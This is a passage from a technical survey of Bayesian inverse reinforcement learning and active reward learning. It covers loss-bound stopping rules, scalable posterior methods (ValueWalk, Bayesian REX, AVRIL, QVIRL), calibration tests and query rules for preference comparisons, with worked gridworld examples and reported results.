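Eleven participants then taught the learner in gridworld and driving, without knowing which stopping rule it used. They gave demonstrations one at a time until the learner stopped, and rated the final policy from 1 to 5. The settings were $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $p = 3$ and $i = 5$.

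| Task and measure | Loss bound | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld, rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving, share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving, rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant. There was no statistically significant difference in the ratings, but the study had too few participants to conclude that the policies were equally good.

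With the loss bound set to the same threshold, people needed to give over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated expert, even though 14% of their choices in gridworld and 8% in driving were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative states to demonstrate, whereas the simulation chose states at random. If so, choosing states thoughtfully saved far more time than ActiveVaR did, although the two comparisons used different demonstrators.

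### When random behaviour is almost optimal

Normalising the loss brings back the problem with near-ties. In the two-action state, choosing the wrong action loses the full difference in reward, while acting at random loses half of it on average. The normalised loss of a wrong choice is therefore 2, whether the difference is 1 or 0.001. For any threshold below 2, the learner can stop only when the probability of a wrong choice is at most 5%. This takes about 16 answers if action 1 is better by 1, and about 4,300 if it is better by 0.05, compared with 480 for the unnormalised loss.

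A near-tie does little harm if another choice in the task matters much more. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in this state or in a second one, where the learner already knows that one of two actions is better by 10. Random behaviour now loses at least 2.5 on average, so a wrong choice that loses 0.05 in the first state has a normalised loss of only 0.01. The problem arises when nearly everything the agent could do is equally good under a sampled reward.

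In longer tasks the ratio can become very large. For example, suppose an agent reaches a trap only by making ten particular moves in a row, with four actions available each time. A random policy falls into the trap about once in a million attempts. If nothing else affects the reward, a policy that always reaches the trap has a normalised loss of about a million.

A large denominator has the opposite effect and can hide serious harm. If only collisions matter and a random driver has 50, a threshold of 0.1 accepts a policy that has 5. A designer who can state an acceptable loss in real units should check the policy against that limit as well. One could also set a minimum for the denominator, equal to the smallest difference in value that matters in the task.

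### Checking after every demonstration

The learner checks its bound after each demonstration and stops the first time it is low enough. Checking repeatedly doesn't make the stated probability wrong if the posterior is correct. Whichever demonstrations led to the stop, the posterior given them assigns at least 95% probability to an acceptable loss. So if the true reward comes from the prior and the expert follows the model, the loss is acceptable in at least 95% of stops.

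The proportion can be much lower for a particular reward. In the two-action state, four identical answers at the start reduce the probability of a wrong choice to 4%, so the learner stops. If action 1 is better by only 0.05, the first four answers agree about one time in eight, and in 45% of those cases they favour the worse action. If it is better by 1, they favour the worse action in fewer than 2% of such cases. (The numbers of answers given earlier assumed choices in their expected proportions, so they leave out these lucky and unlucky runs.)

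Sampling error can make the learner stop too early, because stopping at the first low bound favours underestimates. Suppose the posterior probability of an acceptable loss stays just below 95% for 20 checks, and the learner draws new, independent samples for each check. Each check then has up to a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the learner can stop, so the chance of at least one such error in 20 checks is up to 64%.

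The risk of stopping too early depends on the number of samples. If the probability of an acceptable loss is 93% throughout, a learner with 59 samples has a 24% chance of stopping during the 20 checks. With 1,000 samples, the chance is about 0.02%. With many independent samples, the learner is therefore likely to stop too early only when the demonstrations are almost sufficient. Correlated samples give less protection, and a sampler that gets stuck in one region of the posterior during a single check can make the learner stop asking questions permanently.

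The remedy requires nothing more from the expert. A learner that plans at most 20 checks can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, allowing 0.25% each. With 1,000 samples, it then reports the 969th smallest loss instead of the 962nd, and the minimum number of samples rises from 59 to 117. Alternatively, whenever the bound is low enough to stop, the learner can draw a new set of samples and stop only if the bound computed from them is also low enough.

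### Stopping on a wrong model of the expert

If the learner overestimates the expert's reliability, stopping makes the error permanent. Suppose the expert has $\beta = 1$ and action 1 is better by 1, but the learner assumes $\beta = 5$. The learner stops after only two identical answers, because its estimated probability of a wrong choice is then below 3%. Both answers favour the worse action 7% of the time, and 12% of stops after two answers are wrong.

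Trinh and colleagues tested their rule with varying proportions of suboptimal demonstrations. The rate of false stops stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were. The rule therefore seems to tolerate occasional mistakes, but an expert who makes the same mistake every time could still mislead the learner. Trinh and colleagues, like Ghosal and colleagues, suggest estimating the demonstrator's reliability beforehand.

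Setting a minimum number of questions is another easy precaution. In the two-action example, the expert takes the better action 73% of the time, so ten more answers would probably have corrected the wrong choice even with the wrong $\beta$.

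## Computing these measures in large problems

To measure the value loss or the entropy of the induced actions, a learner has to solve a decision problem for every sampled reward. Solving one takes a fraction of a second in a small grid but, according to Brown and colleagues, more than 10 hours on a graphics processor in an Atari game. At 10 hours each, even the 59 independent samples needed for a 95% bound would take about 25 days, and 100,000 samples would take more than a century.

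### Solving fewer decision problems

These measures take a lot of computation even in small problems. In a grid with 100 states, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 MCMC samples and had to solve a decision problem for each. Their local approximation solved only about 70, with about 50 gradient steps to find the most probable reward and 20 samples around it. This approximation can fail if the posterior has several separate peaks. For example, if the demonstrations fit a goal in either of two corners, the learner may sample only rewards that favor one corner and miss the uncertainty about where to go.

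The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty. The only unknown in this example seems to have been the goal's position, so there were just 100 possible rewards. A learner could solve the problem once for each reward, then update the rewards' probabilities exactly after every answer. With continuous rewards, it can do this approximately using a fixed set of candidate rewards, which works until a few of them hold nearly all the posterior weight.

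ValueWalk, the method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids solving decision problems by computing rewards from Q-values instead of Q-values from rewards. Each reward is the Q-value minus the expected discounted value of the next state. In the six-cell grid, if the Q-value of wading is 6, then $m = 6 - 0.9 \times 10 = -3$. The sampler proposes a complete set of Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and converts them into rewards to evaluate the prior. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, though leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because every step is differentiable, the sampler can use the gradient to make large moves that it is still likely to accept.

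ValueWalk still has to explore a space with one dimension for every state-action pair, or 320 dimensions in an 8×8 grid with five actions. In larger problems, it samples the parameters of a function that approximates the Q-values. The learner also needs new samples after every answer. In their 2025 experiments on query rules, Bajgar and colleagues restarted the sampler for each question, ran 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 more, and used every second sample.

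### Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues avoid planning in a different way, by changing the kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from rankings of demonstrations instead of the expert's choice of actions. The likelihood then depends on the total reward of each demonstration and not on $Q^*$. The method has six steps:

1. Collect demonstrations and rank them. The Atari experiments used 12 demonstrations per game, which gives 66 pairs.
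2. Train a neural network to turn game images into 64 features $\phi(s)$. The training tasks include predicting the player's action, the next features, the time between two images and which demonstration ranks higher, as well as reconstructing the image.
3. Fix the features and write the reward as $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so that only the last-layer weights $w$ remain unknown.
4. Add up the features along each demonstration $\tau$ to get $\Phi_\tau$. The total reward of the demonstration is then $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$.
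5. Sample $w$ by MCMC, using the likelihood

$$P(\text{rankings} \mid w) = \prod_{(i,j):\, j \text{ preferred to } i} \frac{e^{\beta w \cdot \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w \cdot \Phi_i} + e^{\beta w \cdot \Phi_j}}.$$

6. Run the policy under evaluation 100 times and average its total features to get $\Phi_\pi$. Multiplying $\Phi_\pi$ by each sampled $w$ gives a distribution of returns, and its 5% quantile is the lower bound.

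The network processes each demonstration only once. After that, scoring a proposed $w$ takes 12 products of 64 numbers each, and a laptop can generate 100,000 proposals in about five minutes. Evaluating another policy requires new runs of the game but no new sampling.

Policies trained on the learned rewards scored higher on average than the best demonstration in all five games. To test the bounds, Brown and colleagues compared the idle policy described earlier, which scores zero, with four policies saved at different stages of training on the true game score. The table gives the 95% lower bounds on the return for the weakest and strongest saved policies and for the idle one.

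| Game | Weakest saved policy | Strongest saved policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 48.2 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

The bounds ranked the saved policies correctly, except for two in Seaquest with almost equal scores. They ranked the idle policy last in three of the five games. In Seaquest they ranked it far above every saved policy, because it survived for 99,994 steps and nearly all the sampled rewards gave credit for surviving. Adding one ranked segment of idle play lowered its bound to −578.2. The bound can therefore expose a policy that exploits the learned reward, but only if the sampled rewards differ in how they value the exploit.

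Another Beam Rider test compared three policies over 2,000 steps. One exploited the game by moving left and right to stay between the enemies' firing lanes. It scored 2.2 points and had the lowest bound, 10.2. A policy trained on the learned reward had a higher bound than one trained on the true score (38.1 against 19.5) but scored fewer points (649 against 2,135). Because it had been optimised for the learned reward, a high predicted return was weak evidence that it played well.

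Two common substitutes for Bayesian sampling also had problems. Dropout, which randomly switches off weights in the network, gave the idle policy a higher bound than any saved policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. An ensemble of five separately trained networks correctly gave the idle policy a very low bound in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider it ranked the strongest saved policy below the weakest.

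### What Bayesian REX leaves out

The posterior over $w$ doesn't capture uncertainty about the features. Suppose the features in the six-cell grid don't distinguish mud from dry ground, and the learner knows that entering a dry cell gives a reward of 0. Every sampled $w$ then also gives mud a reward of 0, so wading appears to be worth exactly 9 whatever $m$ is. Drawing more samples can't reveal the error. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend on good features, accurate preferences and a sampler that explores the posterior quickly, and leave detecting missing features to future work.

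Because the method never computes an optimal policy, it also bounds the return instead of the value loss. The learner can recover part of the loss cheaply if it has several policies to compare. For a sampled $w$, the loss of $\pi$ is at least

$$\max_{\pi'} \; w \cdot (\Phi_{\pi'} - \Phi_\pi),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the available policies. A large value is a reliable warning under that reward. A small value guarantees nothing, since a much better policy may exist outside the set.

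Rankings can also carry less information than good demonstrations. In 6×6 grids, ordinary Bayesian IRL had an average loss of 0.044 with two optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX had a loss of 1.779 with two ranked random trajectories. With 20 demonstrations, the losses were 0.009 and 0.006 respectively. An optimal move is evidence against every reward that favours another action in that state, but a single ranking only compares the total rewards of two trajectories.

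### AVRIL: an approximate posterior with one Q-function

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting distribution and the posterior. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another.

Chan and van der Schaar applied this to IRL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for each reward, and the other outputs a single estimate of the Q-values. The training objective favours Q-values that explain the expert's actions and a reward distribution close to the prior. A third term, with weight $\lambda$, links the networks by favouring reward distributions that give high density to the rewards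 implied by the Q-values. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL to language models and notes that training is difficult because the Q-network has to fit a reward that is still changing.

AVRIL represents uncertainty about the reward but not about the policy, because its single set of Q-values gives only one set of action probabilities. The entropy of the induced actions, computed from its Q-network, is therefore zero in every state, even before the learner has seen any demonstrations. A learner can instead sample rewards from AVRIL's distribution and compute a policy for each, but this requires the computation that AVRIL was meant to avoid.

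The reward variances are also unreliable, and a simplified calculation suggests why. Take one reward with prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, and suppose its estimated mean already equals the reward implied by the Q-values. If the KL term has a weight of 1, the parts of the objective that depend on the estimated variance $\sigma^2$ are

$$(1-\lambda)\log\sigma - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

which is largest at $\sigma^2 = (1-\lambda)\sigma_0^2$. The variance depends on $\lambda$ and the prior but not on the number of demonstrations. At $\lambda = 0$ it equals the prior variance, and at $\lambda = 1$ it collapses to zero.

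The full method weights the terms differently, but Bajgar and colleagues observed the same pattern in a 3×3 grid in 2026. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior. At $\lambda = 0.2$, five of the nine standard deviations were below 0.2, when they should have been between 40 and 64. At $\lambda = 0.5$, eight were below 0.001.

### Q-based variational IRL

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2026, fits a distribution over the optimal Q-values. Each sampled set of Q-values gives the Boltzmann-rational action probabilities, the best action in every state and the immediate regret of any other action, without further planning. The Bellman equation then gives the corresponding reward. These are most of the quantities the query rules need, but ActiveVaR, which scores the value loss from each state, also needs the value of the apprentice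 policy under each sample.

For every state and action, a neural network produces a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. State-action pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations are needed because demonstrations identify differences between Q-values but not their overall level. In the earlier two-action state, unlimited data would show that action 1 is better by 1, but would leave each reward with a variance of 0.5. Treating the two rewards as independent would give their difference a variance of 1, which implies a 16% chance that action 2 is better.

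QVIRL minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q_R \,\|\, p_R),$$

where $q$ is the fitted distribution over Q-values, $q_R$ is the reward distribution it implies, and $p_R$ is the prior. Neither term has an exact formula, so the method uses two approximations:

- For the first term, it divides each difference in mean Q-values by a factor that grows with the variance of the difference. This moves the predicted probabilities closer to even when the learner is uncertain.
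- For the second, it needs the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, but the mean and variance of the maximum of two are known exactly. QVIRL takes the actions one at a time and treats each intermediate maximum as Gaussian.

A simpler version of the second approximation uses the Q-value of the action with the highest mean. This works well when one action is clearly best. But for two independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68, while the shortcut gives 0 and 1. The learner would then undervalue the next state and overestimate the reward for reaching it.

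Fitting the distribution took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for the grids, Lunar Lander and a highway simulation. On a graphics processor, it took about 90 minutes for the Atari game Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

Bajgar and colleagues first tested active learning in random 8×8 grids. The learner began with one demonstration and chose up to 30 starting states using Reward-EIG, the expected information gain about the reward. The expert demonstrated five steps from each chosen state. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about 10 chosen states, even though the researchers solved a decision problem for each sampled reward to give AVRIL a distribution of Q-values. They concluded that AVRIL's uncertainty wasn't changing enough in response to the new demonstrations.

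In Lunar Lander, the learner chose its questions from 100 states taken from expert play, and each answer was a segment of 10 steps. QVIRL did substantially better on average over 10 runs when it chose questions with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than when it asked random ones. This result supports using QVIRL to choose questions in a task with continuous states, but it doesn't show how close the uncertainty estimates were to the true posterior, because no reference sampler was available at that scale.

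### Are the approximate posteriors calibrated?

A posterior that is too narrow makes the loss bound too small. Suppose the difference between two actions has a posterior mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.64, roughly the spread after ten answers in the two-action state. The 95% quantile of the loss from choosing action 1 is $1.645 \times 0.64 - 0.8 = 0.25$. If an approximation reduces the standard deviation to 0.28, the quantile falls to zero. The order-statistic bound doesn't correct this error, because it accounts only for randomness in sampling from the approximate posterior.

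Bajgar and colleagues checked calibration in 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A calibrated 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Share of expert action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
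| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Average return in the worst 10% of cases, for a policy chosen to maximise it | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

AVRIL is clearly overconfident, even though the researchers tuned $\lambda$ in its favour on separate grids. If its intervals were centred correctly, 52% coverage would mean that its standard deviations were about 43% of the right size, the same reduction as in the example above.

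QVIRL's coverage is close to ideal, but the test is weak because the true rewards were drawn from the learner's prior. A learner that ignored every demonstration would also have achieved 90% coverage. If the reported spread of 3 is a standard deviation, that learner's average log density would be −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. The 25 expert actions evidently provided little information about most of the 64 rewards.

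The last two rows are more relevant to decisions, and QVIRL does worse on them. Its predicted action probabilities differ from ValueWalk's by 0.207 on average, which is not much less than the difference for AVRIL. The last row gives worst-case returns evaluated under ValueWalk's posterior, on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and optimal behaviour 100 under the true reward. Choosing a policy to do well in its worst 10% of cases raised QVIRL's result only from 49.0 to 49.7. Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL reproduces the tails of the posterior less accurately than the mean, and a 95% loss bound depends on the tails.

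The printed objective can also make the posterior too wide when there are many demonstrations. Its first term averages over Q-values before taking the logarithm, so only the average prediction has to match the expert. Standard variational inference averages the logarithms instead, so the penalty for unnecessary spread grows with every observation.

In the two-action state with a true difference of 1, unlimited data should reduce the variance of the difference from 2 to zero. Under QVIRL's objective and its approximation for the first term, the best-fitting Gaussian instead has a mean of 1.21 and a variance of 1.53. The 95% loss quantile would stay at 0.83, and a learner waiting for it to fall below 0.1 would never stop. The calibration test had too few repeated observations to reveal this. The close match with ValueWalk over 30 questions suggests the effect is modest at that scale.

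Continuous tasks add another source of error because the KL term has an adjustable weight, and the designer's choice of weight partly determines the width of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues checked coverage only in grids, and they gave the learner the expert's true $\beta$.

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX's Atari bounds with game scores by rank, using preferences that came from the true scores. These results don't show the bounds' coverage because the learned returns and the game scores are in different units.

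A designer can test the loss bound by simulation. Each run draws a reward from the prior, generates demonstrations from a simulated expert, fits the posterior, and checks whether the bound is at least as large as the apprentice's true loss. A run needs an optimal policy only for the drawn reward, and simulating the expert already requires that policy. One hundred runs are enough to show that a 95% bound holds only 80% of the time, and fitting their posteriors would take between 3 and 25 hours on one core at QVIRL's reported speeds. These runs test the approximation but not the assumed prior or model of the expert.

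## Which reward differences should count: comparisons and changed environments

So far the apprentice has acted in the same environment as the expert. In practice, environments change, for example when someone builds a wall or a robot gets a new arm. Different behaviour can then be optimal under the same reward, so uncertainty about policies depends on the environment in which the learner computes them.

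### Paying for the action or for the outcome

Suppose an agent chooses once between action $a$, which leads to state X, and action $b$, which leads to state Y. One candidate reward gives 1 for taking action $a$, wherever it leads. The other gives 1 for reaching X, whichever action the agent takes. The learner assigns them equal probability.

While $a$ leads to X, both rewards give $a$ a Q-value of 1 and $b$ a Q-value of 0. An expert with $\beta = 1$ takes $a$ with probability 0.73 under either reward, so demonstrations can never distinguish them. If $a$ instead leads to Y and $b$ to X, the optimal action under one reward is the opposite of that under the other, and acting on the wrong reward loses 1.

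| | $a$ leads to X | $a$ leads to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best action if the reward pays for $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Best action if the reward pays for reaching X | $a$ | $b$ |
| Entropy of the best action | 0 | 1 bit |
| Expected loss of the apprentice | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information from one answer by the expert | 0 | 0.16 bits |

A learner that measures expected loss only in the first environment will conclude that it has nothing left to learn, even though one answer in the second environment would lower the expected loss there from 0.5 to 0.27.

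The two rewards differ by S'-redistribution, which keeps each action's expected reward fixed. Since $a$ never leads to Y in the first environment, the reward for that transition could be anything.

Potential shaping can also cause harm, depending on how the learner stores the reward. In the six-cell grid, a bonus of 0.9 for entering dry 1 and a penalty of 1 for leaving it cancel out. Suppose $m = -3$ and the learner stores the bonus as a reward for moving down at the start. If a change to the grid swaps the effects of "down" and "right" there, wading earns the bonus while the detour still incurs the penalty. By the stored reward, wading is worth 6.9 and the detour 6.39, so the apprentice wades and loses 1.29. If the learner had stored the bonus as a reward for entering dry 1, it would still cancel the penalty.

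### Questions about pairs of trajectories

The same choice of what to measure arises when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. The learner shows a person two trajectories, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, and asks which is better. Researchers usually model the answer as in Bayesian REX, using the Boltzmann formula with total rewards in place of Q-values.

Comparisons can reveal reward differences that don't show up in demonstrations. In the grid, suppose the learner is unsure whether the reward includes the shaping terms for dry 1. It asks a person to compare the move from the start to dry 1 with the move from dry 2 to dry 3. Both moves are worth 0 without shaping, but shaping makes the first worth 0.9, and the person then prefers it with probability 0.71. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the answer provides 0.03 bits about a difference that can't change any route.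 A learner that chooses questions by information gain therefore ignores shaping when the expert demonstrates, because shaping doesn't affect the demonstrations, but it may ask about shaping when people compare fragments.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose comparisons by a different score, called volume removal. Their learner keeps a distribution over reward weights. Each answer multiplies the density at every weight vector by the probability of that answer given those weights, which reduces the total volume. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed to converge, and in a driving simulation their method learned faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions.

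*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes the objective in its cautious form. For each question, the learner finds the volume that either answer would remove, takes the smaller of the two, and asks the question for which this is largest. If the distribution has total volume 1 before the question, the score is

$$\min\{\,1 - P(\xi_A \text{ preferred} \mid D),\; 1 - P(\xi_B \text{ preferred} \mid D)\,\}.$$

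The maximum is 0.5, which the learner reaches whenever it considers both answers equally likely, as it does when the two trajectories are identical. The rule therefore has the same defect as the one that kept selecting queries about the jail, because it doesn't separate the learner's uncertainty from the person's randomness. *APReL* (2021), a software library of query rules for preference learning, notes that volume removal often produces pairs of very similar trajectories.

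Bıyık and colleagues replaced the score with expected information gain about the weights. The new score subtracts the person's own randomness, so a pair of identical trajectories scores zero. The learner favours questions that it can't answer but the person can answer easily.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* compared information gain with volume removal, using simulated users in four tasks and people in three, one of which used a physical robot. Information gain learned faster and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Several volume removal questions showed people trajectories they couldn't tell apart. Allowing people to answer "about equal" greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still converged faster.

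*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to rewards that aren't weighted sums of given features. It models the reward as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs have similar values. The goal is still to learn the reward itself, whether or not the remaining uncertainty affects behaviour.

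### Questions that separate policies

One alternative is to learn the expert's policy without a reward function. The learner in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) has a posterior over the parameters $\theta$ of that policy. It shows the expert two short trajectories from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to what its own policy would do.

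Let $d(\xi,\theta)$ be the expected distance between $\xi$ and a trajectory generated by policy $\theta$, adding up the differences in states and actions at each step. The expert prefers $\xi_A$ with probability

$$F\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_B,\theta) - d(\xi_A,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures the expert's unreliability. Wilson and colleagues tested two query rules:

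- *Query by disagreement* draws a state and two policies from the posterior, and asks about their trajectories if the expected distance between them exceeds a threshold.
- *Expected belief change* generates a set of candidate questions and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior over policies most.

With a simulated expert, the learner needed 50 questions to control an underpowered car on a hill when it chose them by expected belief change, and more than 500 to do as well when it chose them at random. Choosing questions by expected belief change also helped in balancing a pole on a cart, but made little difference in two other tasks. For a swinging robot, 25 random questions were enough. For balancing a bicycle, the designers had already decided which behaviour mattered by restricting the starting states to nearly balanced positions, where bad policies were easy to recognise.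 Expected belief change was usually slightly better than query by disagreement, but about ten times slower.

A posterior over policies doesn't show what would happen if the environment changed. In the action-or-state example, the learner would infer "take $a$" and keep taking $a$ after the swap, as if the action itself were rewarded. Distance between trajectories is also a poor measure of how much their values differ, since two very different routes can be equally good.

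Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, kept the reward and scored the value at stake. Their learner looks for two plausible rewards whose optimal trajectories do badly under each other. If $\xi_A$ is optimal for $R_A$ and $\xi_B$ for $R_B$, the score is

$$P(R_A \mid D)\,P(R_B \mid D)\left[R_A(\xi_A) - R_A(\xi_B) + R_B(\xi_B) - R_B(\xi_A)\right],$$

and the learner asks the person to compare $\xi_A$ with $\xi_B$. In the grid, if $m$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $-3$, the two losses are 0.71 and 1.29 and the score is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. For $-20$ and $-30$ the score is zero, because the detour is optimal under both.

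In simulations, this rule converged faster than one based on the entropy of the weights, and its questions were easier to answer. Wilde and colleagues left a user study to future work. The rule also needs the optimal trajectory for every candidate reward, which limits it to problems the learner can solve quickly.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, combined information gain with a focus on policies. Their method, IDRL, first collects a set of candidate policies by sampling rewards from the posterior and solving the decision problem for each. It then works in two steps. First, it finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

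$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\!\left(G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\right),$$

where $G(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$. Second, it asks the question whose answer gives the most information about $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$.

They explain this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four moves, and two policies could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither can collect the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn. A learner trying to identify every reward would ask about all four.

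The cancellation is easy to see in the algebra. The return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights $f^\pi$ that count how often the policy visits each state. If the reward posterior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\right] = (f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2})^\top\, \Sigma\, (f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}).$$

The cherry has the same weight in both policies, so its rating cancels out of the difference between them. If the ratings are independent and each has variance 1, the difference starts with a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to zero.

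Lindner and colleagues decided against targeting information about which policy is optimal, because the learner would have to track a distribution over all policies, and because it doesn't matter which policy is best when their returns are nearly equal.

They tested IDRL in two tasks where a simulated robot moves along a corridor and has to stop at a goal. The table gives the loss after a simulated expert had rated 20 short clips.

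| Query rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because the learner asked about the whole corridor, including parts that didn't help improve its policy. IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved on from there as the policy improved. But it took about 40 hours with frequent updates, compared with two to three hours for the other rules.

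IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a driving task, it did only slightly better than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. A version for neural networks learned faster on average across eight standard control tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons, but it did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks.

The first step of IDRL can also pick the wrong pair, because the entropy of a Gaussian difference depends only on its variance. Suppose three candidate policies have independent returns with means of 5, 0 and 5 and variances of 3, 6 and 1. IDRL compares the first two because the difference between their returns has the highest variance, 9. If the apprentice used the first policy, its expected loss from the chance that the second is better would be only 0.06, compared with 0.80 for the third. Sampling rarely puts a policy as poor as the second in the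 candidate set, but a learner that seldom updates the set may keep a policy that later answers have made unlikely to be optimal.

### Choosing which rewards count as equal

All these rules decide in advance which differences matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer make that decision. The designer supplies an alignment function $f(R,R')$, which is high when two rewards are equivalent for the intended use. The learner then asks the question after which two rewards drawn from the posterior should agree most:

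$$\arg\max_Q \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\left[P(q \mid Q,R)\,P(q \mid Q,R')\,f(R,R')\right]}{P(q \mid Q, D)}.$$

Here $q$ is a possible answer to question $Q$, and $R$ and $R'$ are independent draws from the current posterior. The fraction gives more weight to pairs of rewards that both make the answer likely. This weighting makes the rule practical because the learner can evaluate every question with one set of samples, instead of sampling a new posterior for each possible answer. Information gain is the special case where $f$ is the log of the updated posterior density.

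In the six-cell grid, suppose $m$ is $-20$ or $-30$ with probability 0.45 each and $-1$ with probability 0.1. The learner can ask a person with $\beta = 1$ to compare crossing the mud with paying a toll of either 25 or 5. Let $f$ be 1 if two rewards imply the same best route and 0 otherwise, so the score is the probability that two draws agree on the best route.

| Question | Information about $m$ | Agreement in the original grid | Agreement after the dry route floods |
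|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Cross the mud or pay 25? | 0.94 bits | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Cross the mud or pay 5? | 0.45 bits | 0.996 | 0.55 |

Information gain selects the toll of 25, which separates $-20$ from $-30$, but that difference is irrelevant in the original grid. The general rule selects the toll of 5, which reveals whether wading could be worthwhile. Now suppose the dry route floods and the only alternative to the mud is an equally short road with a toll of 25. The apprentice should cross the mud if $m = -20$ and pay the toll if $m = -30$, and the wrong choice loses 5. The general rule now selects the toll of 25 as well, because the intended environment has changed, although the person and the posterior are the same.

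Ellis and colleagues used three alignment functions:

- *Log-likelihood* compares the answers that two rewards predict for a chosen set of questions.
- *EPIC distance* compares two rewards after removing differences due to shaping and scale.
- The *ρ-projection* turns each reward into Boltzmann probabilities over a chosen set of trajectories and measures the distance between the results. It checks whether two rewards rank the trajectories in the same order and by similar margins.

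Log-likelihood and the ρ-projection should use questions or trajectories from the environment where the apprentice will act, even if the learner can ask only about a different environment.

They tested the rule by learning in one setting and evaluating in another. In the first experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the target setting. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward was then evaluated on a different model of arm. In the third, the learner used comparisons of Reddit comments from a pet health forum to judge the quality of comments on philosophy. Simulated users gave all the answers, and about 95% of those answers were consistent with the true reward.

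The new rule did better than information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85%. However, only the new rule had access to the target setting, so the results show the value of knowing that setting more than the value of a particular alignment function. In the Reddit experiment, the log-likelihood version did better than the ρ-projection version even on the ρ-projection measure.

A designer can also set $f$ to minus the value loss, but this assumes that the apprentice acts on one reward drawn at random from the posterior. If $m$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $-3$, that apprentice loses 0.50 in expectation, while one that acts on the mean reward, as in Expected Myopic Gain, loses only 0.36.

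### Reward models for language models

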